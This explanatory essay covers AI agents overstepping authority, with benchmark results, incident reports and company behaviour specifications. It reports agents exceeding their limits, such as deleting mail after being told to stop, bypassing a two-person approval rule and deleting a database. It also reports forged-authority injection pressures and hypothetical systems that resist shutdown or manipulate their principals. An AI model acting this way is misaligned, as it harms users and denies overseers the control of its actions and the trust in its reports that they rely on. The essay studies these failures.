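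The agent still has to infer some of that scope, because nobody lists every action they would allow. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In their example, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of some important passwords. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the backup, and a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would not have detected this.

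People can object to overreach even when it does no damage. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts that the agent did something competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. Of the study's 20 participants, 15 wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

### What users complain about

To find out how agents let people down, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find 6,623 instances in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted these into 23 categories. Three of the categories are about how far an agent should go alone:

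- **Unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5%):** The agent did work outside the task.
- **Under-escalation (4.2%):** It took a consequential action without asking.
- **Over-escalation (1.2%):** It asked when it should have gone ahead.

These are shares of reported failures, not failure rates. Nobody knows how many tasks the same people's agents completed without trouble, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a needless question. The communities also mostly discussed coding.

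Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios about five of the categories. How often respondents had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often Reddit users reported it. For example, 13 of 16 respondents had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but such behaviour made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports.

Participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. They considered acting without necessary confirmation both serious and hard to notice. They rated needless questions only 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. However, about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating, and these people tended to rate failures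 as more serious than those who had. Participants also only estimated how easy a failure would be to notice, and the survey didn't test whether they noticed it.

After their agent overstepped, one participant discarded all its changes and redid the work by hand. They now check what the agent has changed instead of trusting its summary. Even so, they called the failure only slightly serious and expected to delegate again.

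### A benchmark of authorisation

To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a description of success, and one or more actions that the user hasn't authorised. The software doesn't block those actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and otherwise stays silent.

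Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The researchers identified 14 kinds of pressure. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings and nine from elsewhere, including two that involve malicious messages or files. The table lists six of the 14, with invented inbox examples.

| Pressure | Inbox example |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | She asks for "old mail" to go, without saying how old |
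| An instruction that no longer applies | Last month she let the agent delete newsletters while she was short of space |
| A tempting item nearby | A folder of old receipts sits beside the promotions it has to sort |
| A slow permitted route | It can archive ten messages at a time or delete the whole folder at once |
| Encouragement from someone without authority | A colleague writes that she won't mind |
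| Forged authority (malicious) | A fake notice from the IT department says she has approved the deletion |

The researchers ran every task with four models (GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The agents overstepped in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. Because every task in the benchmark included a temptation, this rate doesn't measure how often agents overstep on ordinary tasks. The study is the source of the figure that SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) attributes to researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.51%, from separate tests of coding agents.

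GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least, in 15.4% of runs, and GLM 5.3 most, in 23.7%. Both completed about 95% of the tasks, so success at the task was no guide to whether an agent would stay within its authority. The researchers also compared different conditions:

| Comparison | Runs that overstepped | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping would or wouldn't cause direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
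| Malicious or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

The overall result for reasoning effort combines opposite changes. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The rate may be lower under malicious pressure because companies have worked to train models to resist such attacks.

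All four models overstepped less when they consulted the user, but this doesn't prove that consulting was the cause. The agents decided when to ask, and may have asked on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also always replied and never approved a forbidden action, while a real user might be busy or say yes without reading. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs where it overstepped, but in 214 of those it did so only after its first unauthorised action.

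When the researchers ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration, agents overstepped at least once in 24% of cases. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. So the same agents probably tend to overstep on the same tasks, which should make the problem easier to find by testing.

It is not always clear whether an agent has done more than it was asked. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venues, cities and ticket types. A human judge thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge rated it as reasonable context. The two judges agreed on 97 of 100 runs. However, each task names its forbidden actions in advance, so an agent could overstep in some other way without affecting the score.

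### What changes as agents act alone

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares failures at two levels of autonomy. It sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds. A person was involved at each step in 453 of the incidents, and in the other 242 the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched.

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but greater autonomy changed their form. The most common was going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool to make her photo look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, though she could discard the result. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

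People may also have no time to intervene. Of 60 incidents in which someone could see a failure but couldn't stop it in time, 54 involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Other failures affect people who never used the agent. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore that member's place.

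An agent can also use authority from one task in another. Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug. It used them to bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes how systems fail but doesn't prevent failure. Their data can't show whether this is true, because the incident databases don't record how often people used each kind of system without trouble. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is to give users controls between letting an agent do everything and switching it off. With a control that limited Operator to reporting what it found, the journalist would have received a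 list of egg prices.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted mail belonging to Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta. She had used the same procedure on a test inbox for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she told it to check the affected inbox too and wait for her approval.

Willison describes the screenshot Yue posted of what followed. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut it down there.

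Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reported that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, and Wang and colleagues reported that it permanently deleted more than 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete them. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Yue's post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, and speakers at a technology conference in Barcelona discussed who should be responsible when an agent does something like this.

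Yue blamed compaction for losing her instruction to wait. That would explain why the agent started deleting but not why it continued, since her messages telling it to stop were new. The agent may not have read them until it had finished a series of commands, though none of these accounts establishes that.

The agent's own account does little to show whether it still had Yue's instruction when it deleted her mail. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles. But her question reminded it of the instruction, and language models often agree with what users tell them about the models' past behaviour. The agent also promised to get explicit approval in future and recorded this in its memory as a hard rule.

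### Forgetting, pressure to finish and misread permission

*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated Yue's task in an experiment, and the results give her explanation some support. Repeating the instruction just after compaction more than halved the number of sessions in which the agent deleted mail, so forgetting probably accounted for most but not all of those cases.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of forgetting. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier, and therefore more often, barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the summaries were losing rules.

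Forgetting can't explain most of the overstepping in the authorisation benchmark, though. Runs lasted no more than 35 turns, and one of the three frameworks didn't use compaction. Agents overstepped in 19.7% of runs in that framework, and in 18.1% and 19.6% in the other two.

Some agents may overstep because they are trying too hard to finish the task. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and was still looking when it ran out of turns. But trying too hard to finish doesn't explain cases like Emily's, where the agent didn't need the unauthorised action to complete the task. Configurations that completed more tasks didn't overstep more or less often than the others, although that is weak evidence about why an agent overstepped in any single run.

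The best evidence that agents misread permission comes from Qu and colleagues, who wrote two versions of each task with the same goal and files. The only difference was that one version stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never overstepped when it had this statement, but did so in 17.1% of the same tasks without it, so it must have assumed it had more permission than it did. OpenAI has also described agents that treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had approved.

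These causes can work together. An agent that loses "wait for my approval" during compaction is in the same position as one that never received the instruction, and it deletes mail only if it also assumes that deletion is allowed. Yue's agent may have assumed this more readily because it had permission to archive mail in her other accounts.

Stating the scope in the request helps, but users can't foresee everything an agent might do, and the statement may be lost. Another option is to make the agent stop and ask, as the OpenHands framework does. In tests by Qu and colleagues, agents in OpenHands overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model and the version of the task, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. But in the authorisation benchmark, OpenHands had a rate of 18.1%, hardly better than the other frameworks, so its advantage probably depends on the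 settings or the kind of task.

Limits enforced by software, like the agreed scopes described earlier, don't depend on what the agent remembers or infers. An agent with no access to a delete function can't delete anything. But it is difficult to set limits that still let the agent do its job. Yue would have needed different limits for different accounts, because she wanted the agent to archive mail in some of them without asking.

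## Following intent as a design aim

The large AI companies want their models to work out what a person intends and act on it within limits, according to the documents they publish on model behavior. They have chosen this over having agents follow the literal wording of every request, which would be one way to prevent overreach. Some alignment researchers think aiming to follow intent could also keep far more capable systems safe, while others think such systems will need good values of their own.

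### The letter and the spirit

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule called "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions". It tells the model to consider the context and people's probable goals as well as the wording. If the intent is still unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.

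A robust answer works under several readings. For example, an answer about how long to boil an egg can give times for both soft and hard eggs. A safe guess relies on one reading that would do little harm if wrong, as with archiving in the inbox example. OpenAI adds that a model acting as an agent should be cautious, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". Taken literally, this would favour doing nothing, because an agent that does nothing can't delete mail by mistake. OpenAI presumably wants the model to weigh the risk of irreversible harm against the value of completing the task, so the model needs to follow the intent of this rule too.

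The model should take special care in three situations:

- The instruction doesn't seem to fit what the user wants.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not".
- It is unclear where the instruction came from.

In each case, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The school-trip organiser's request for a reminder to "everyone who has paid" is an example of the second. For the third, OpenAI imagines a user who pastes in an article about productivity and wants a summary for their team. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant to include that instruction.

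OpenAI also limits what a model may do with its guesses about someone's goals. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative. It can object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

To avoid asking trivial questions, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This assumption is a prior, in the sense used earlier, and it will fit some people badly. OpenAI's example is a user who asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The recommended reply is vague because the user might be a parent with a child listening. An adult who wanted a plain answer won't get one, but that does less harm than spoiling the story for a child.

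The intent of OpenAI and the developer counts as well as the user's. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's. For example, if a developer tells a model to give cooking advice in a recipe app and a user asks it for sports news, the model should decline, because the developer probably wanted it to stick to cooking even if the instructions never mentioned sport.

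### Between literalism and paternalism

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It explained that models increasingly need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

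According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails in unanticipated cases, where its abilities would be most useful. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own, which is paternalism or worse. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to new information, an overlooked consequence or more time to think. The model can then raise these points, for example with someone about to send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one they have already made.

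Suppose the woman with the inbox has quarrelled with her sister and tells the agent to permanently delete every message her sister has sent. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she will regret this within a month. It can tell her that she won't be able to recover the messages and offer to move them to the bin instead. If she still wants them gone, it should delete them. If it secretly kept a copy, or moved them to the bin and reported that it had deleted them, it would be deceiving her and acting on a decision she never made.

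The agent has reason not to act on its prediction, even if the prediction is probably right. Acting on it would prevent the user from making the choice herself, so nobody could check whether the prediction was correct. The messages are also hers to delete, even if she later wishes she hadn't.

The line is hard to draw, though, because interpreting any request involves some prediction. When the agent assumes that "Clean up my inbox" doesn't cover family photos, it is predicting how she would react to losing them. A prediction can reasonably fill a gap like this one, where she hasn't said anything about the photos. It is a much weaker reason to override an instruction when she has been clear, as she was about her sister's messages.

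People's instructions can also conflict over time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the August 2026 version, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants to order a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should neither place the order immediately nor refuse outright. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, but here the user made the earlier request to restrain their later self.

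Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples teach the model little about difficult cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy in this sense because a single question would annoy hardly anyone. A harder case would be a user who had answered the same question four times that week and was losing patience.

He also criticises OpenAI for merging two kinds of failure that it used to list separately: pursuing the wrong goal and carrying out the right one badly.

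The new version also tells the model to separate what a user said from what it has inferred about them. This matters more as assistants remember past conversations. If an agent records "wants promotions deleted" after the woman merely ignored some ads, it may later treat its own guess as her instruction.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists attention to a person's immediate desires as one part of helpfulness. Claude should interpret those desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

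Claude should also consider the person's final goals (the reasons behind the request) and the unstated standards they expect it to meet. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it sees, though it need not fix them. The programmer would also expect Claude to keep using the same programming language. Claude should respect people's autonomy as well. If the programmer wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to do it their way.

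On everyday requests, this is close to OpenAI's position. The companies differ more in how they justify it. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as concerned mainly with character and virtue. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgment and good values to imposing strict rules.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The company also rejects the idea that capable models need only a short rule such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong,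 but it doesn't settle which trade-offs between values to make. A short rule would leave those choices to the model and give the public nothing specific to debate.

The argument about public debate is the stronger one. OpenAI can't avoid moral judgments by telling models to follow instructions, because it still decides which instructions they must refuse and what they should assume about users. Writing those decisions down at least makes them easier to challenge.

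Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if it can finish only by working around a rule. For example, if an email agent was barred from emptying the bin and couldn't free enough space any other way, it would have to leave the bin alone and report failure, however strong the evidence was that the user wanted the space. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

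### Do what I mean and check

These documents govern models that people can still usually supervise. In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that a similar aim, which he called "do what I mean and check", would suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about any subject. The system's central aim would be to carry out instructions as its principal, the person or group in charge of it, meant them. Before any major action, it would check that it had understood them.

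Herd compares such a system to a good employee. When asked to prepare a report for the first time, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When told to increase sales of one product, they don't take customers from another to do it. Even if they are quite certain that their boss badly wants a holiday, they don't clear the boss's calendar without asking.

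Herd's system would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but its aim would be to follow their instructions. It would therefore have no reason to stop deferring once it was sure of someone's preferences, whereas the machine in an assistance game would.

Herd gives two main reasons for thinking this is easier than giving a system the right values. The first is that a system following an instruction only needs to know what one person meant on one occasion, which language models are already good at working out. Specifying human values would require designers to settle many ethical questions well enough to cover a future nobody can foresee.

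The second reason is that a person can correct mistakes as they appear. If a system misreads an instruction, the person can say so, add detail or tell it to stop. They can also ask it what it is trying to do and use its answers to find faults in its training. A system that started out only roughly right could therefore improve over time, whereas one acting independently on slightly wrong values might keep acting on them indefinitely.

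Herd accepts that the second argument depends on the person noticing the mistake while they can still do something about it. He expects AI to go from roughly human to far beyond human ability over months or years, which would leave time for questions and redesign. If it happened in days, he thinks the plan might be hopeless. He doesn't recommend building such a system, since he thinks a pause in development might be wiser. He defends the aim partly because he expects developers to try it anyway, since it resembles what they already do and would let them keep control.

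### How much a system should read into a request

Doing what a user means can require very different amounts of guessing. In "Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy", an entry on Arbital, a now defunct website for explaining technical ideas, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked systems by how much they understand about their users. The table paraphrases his levels and adds invented inbox examples.

| What the system understands | What it could do for the woman with the inbox |
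|---|---|
| Nothing about people's intentions | Carry out the command within fixed limits |
| What people generally care about | Point out that a plan would delete family photos |
| What the user expects to happen | Point out that archiving won't free the space she expects |
| Why the user is asking | Infer from the storage warning that she wants space |
| What further knowledge might change her mind | Warn her that she may need some of the messages later |
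| What she would want if she knew and reasoned as well as the system | Do that without waiting to be told |

At the second-to-last level, Yudkowsky recommends that the system warn the user rather than do what it thinks she would have said, unless people have very good reason to trust its model of her. OpenAI's rule about predicted decisions sets a similar limit. The last level corresponds to extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want with more knowledge and better reasoning.

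A system with a more accurate model of human psychology isn't always safer. It would be better at deceiving people if something else about it went wrong, and it might be right so often that its users stopped checking. Yudkowsky suggests that using such a model only to flag problems in plans may be safer than also using it to invent them, which gives the system more ways to go wrong.

Correction is possible at any of these levels, but understanding people better isn't enough to make a system corrigible, because it could interpret "stop" correctly and still carry on. Herd's proposal is meant to make a system stop when told to, because stopping is one of the instructions its principal can give.

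### When an instruction would stop the task

In 2025 Herd published several objections to his own proposal, including that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. If its only aim is to free five gigabytes by tonight, an instruction to stop would interfere with that aim, and a capable enough system might prevent the user from giving it.

He suggests making future instructions more important than the current task. But a system whose first priority was to remain available for instructions would have a reason to refuse to shut down. So he proposes a ranking:

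1. Shut down when the principal says so.
2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the current instruction.

Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy fix, though he points out that language models can already rank several goals fairly well. Even with this ranking, a system could obey every order to shut down and still try to influence whether anyone gave one, so it would need a further rule against that.

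OpenAI added a principle on correction in October 2026 that users and developers can't override. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must accept that its judgment may be wrong even when it is certain. It may object through proper channels, but it can't hide information or evade monitoring. The same applies to people's control of future models. A model could understand every request correctly and still break any of these rules, which is a good reason to state them separately from the guidance on intent.

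Both sets of rules work only if training produces a system that has these priorities. Critics say Herd skips the hardest part of alignment, because a system may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently later. Herd replies that he deliberately set this problem aside, since it affects any aim developers choose. That is fair when comparing following intent with giving a system good values, but his argument therefore can't show that either approach would work.

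Herd worries that the aims of training can conflict, because developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd also worries that if a system remembers how it resolved one conflict, it may apply that conclusion to later cases, so that its behaviour gradually changes. For example, an email agent might decide once that "tidy up" covers deleting receipts, save this as a note, and rely on the note for years.

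### Whose instructions to follow

"Do what I mean" leaves open who "I" is. If a group is in charge, its members may disagree. Someone could impersonate the principal, or the principal could die without a successor. OpenAI's order of authority handles conflicts between a developer and a user, but not between two equals. Suppose two colleagues share a mailbox, and one tells the agent to delete old contracts while the other tells it to keep them. Under the October 2025 rule that a later message replaces an earlier one of equal rank, the agent would follow whichever colleague wrote last.

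A perfectly obedient system would also help people do harm. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found wordings that get round the training, which is called jailbreaking. A system whose strongest aim was to follow instructions might be especially vulnerable. Herd suggests limiting who can use the most powerful systems and having a second system watch for suspicious requests, though he doubts these measures would be perfect. Some of his critics expect real AGI to be much harder to fool than current models, and he grants that they may be right.

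He considers the spread of such systems a more serious problem. If many people each controlled an AGI that could improve itself and invent weapons, the advantage might go to whoever attacked first. He thinks governments would have to keep the number of these systems small, and he points out that the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But concentrating control is also dangerous, because a system that does what its principal means would do so even if the principal were a tyrant.

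### Consequences nobody foresees

An instruction can be clear, well meant and still disastrous if neither the person nor the system has thought through its consequences. Herd proposes that the system predict the likely results of any major request and report them before it acts. This should help whenever the system foresees consequences that the person doesn't. It won't help with effects that the system also misses, and Herd accepts that the check is only as good as the system's predictions.

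A system that foresees thousands of effects also has to choose which ones to report. That choice requires some idea of what the person cares about, so much of the problem of learning values comes back. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, grants that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps, but he doubts that it avoids the problems of obedient AI in the end.

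### Systems that shape the answers they get

Checking with a person is useful only if the answer is really theirs. A leading question can turn a weak preference into a "yes", as the earlier storage example showed. A more capable system could do the same without lying, by choosing which facts to present, when to ask or how to describe the alternatives. If an email agent found that the woman approved any plan summarised in one cheerful sentence, it could get permission for almost anything while claiming to follow her wishes.

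Herd sees this danger too, since a system whose main goal was to follow future instructions would have a reason to make those instructions easy, for example by steering its principal towards simple requests. He suggests standing orders against coercing the principal, and careful questioning about the system's methods before it becomes capable enough to manipulate anyone. But the standing orders might be hard to apply, because there is no sharp boundary between explaining a plan well and persuading the principal to accept it.

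Someone can order a system to tell the truth but still prefer pleasant answers and reward the system for giving them. Some critics therefore doubt that following instructions can make up for a lack of wisdom in the people giving them. The problem is hardest to correct on questions where no clear result ever shows who was right, such as which politician to support. Under OpenAI's October 2026 revision, according to Newsroom America, users can explicitly ask a model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

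### Checks that people can't keep up with

The more a system does, the more it has to check. A system that misreads one instruction in 100 has a 63% chance of misreading at least one over 100 instructions. If it asks its user to confirm each reading and the user catches 90% of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%. But if the user catches only 13.6%, which is how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the chance is still 58%. Asking people to confirm more often could lower the share of errors they catch.

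Some checks are also too hard for the user to answer. Willison quotes a review by the programmer Theo Browne, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. Two hours in, the agent stopped to ask him which of two cryptically named files one of its components wrote video clips to. Browne complained that no user could understand such a question, let alone have a view on it. Picking a file name at random would have made the choice look like his without giving him any real control over it.

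A system can restate some technical questions in terms of their consequences. A user might be able to answer "Should I keep the old clips or replace them?", for example. But the user then has to trust the restatement too. If a system's plan is too complicated for anyone to follow, people may be able to judge only its summary. They could ask a second AI system to check the summary, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. This seriously limits Herd's argument about error, since a mistake that nobody can recognise doesn't get corrected.

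### The case for good values

People who would rather give a system good values base their case on many of these problems. As AI becomes more capable, people will find more ways to ask for things that harm others, often without intending the harm. A list of forbidden requests can't cover them all, and a system that refuses out of trained habit is easy to trick. A system that understood why harm matters, and cared about it, could weigh the interests of people who never gave it an instruction.

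They also question whether following intent avoids the problem of values. To do exactly what someone means in every situation, a system would need to know almost everything that person cares about. One of their examples is a smoker who keeps trying to quit. The smoker may want to stop and see each cigarette as a mistake, or may want to smoke and be mistaken in trying to quit. If the smoker asks for cigarettes, the system needs a view about which wish should count.

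Herd agrees that following instructions perfectly would require understanding values perfectly, but he thinks an imperfect version can still be safe. The smoker can tell the system which wish should count, and can change their mind later. A system acting on its own view of the smoker's good would have to judge that good correctly without such guidance.

Anthropic's constitution makes the different argument that a model trained only to conform might refuse to help build a biological weapon because its developer forbade it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. If the model stopped accepting the developer's authority, it would have no other ethical grounding. Anthropic also worries that training a model for obedience and indifference could have unwanted effects on the rest of its character. For related reasons, Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed its sections on loving humanity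 and being curious. OpenAI treated them as style guidance, but he thinks they are much more than that and should have become more prominent.

The main argument against relying on a system's values is that nobody knows how to be sure they are good. If developers get them slightly wrong, a system confident in its own judgment has little reason to let people change them. Researchers disagree most about emergencies. Some think that protecting the world from dangerous AI may require drastic steps that no human would order, and they would want a system with good values to take them. Others think alignment is meant to prevent machines from taking drastic steps without permission.

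Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI systems that follow instructions. Most customers want an assistant that works for them, and few would pay for one that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity. This makes it likely that companies will build such systems, but it isn't evidence that the systems are safer.

Anthropic tries to combine the two approaches. It wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse requests it finds wrong, but to give an even higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude can object openly, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape control to get its way. Anthropic concedes that this takes on some of the risks of both extremes. Claude's values could be wrong, and its respect for oversight could fail or lead it to accept a bad decision.

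Herd would use the two approaches in sequence. He hopes that people could first use an obedient system to help work out what good values are and how to give them to a machine, and only then build a system that acts on its own judgment. The principals would have to recognise when that point had come and be willing to give up control.
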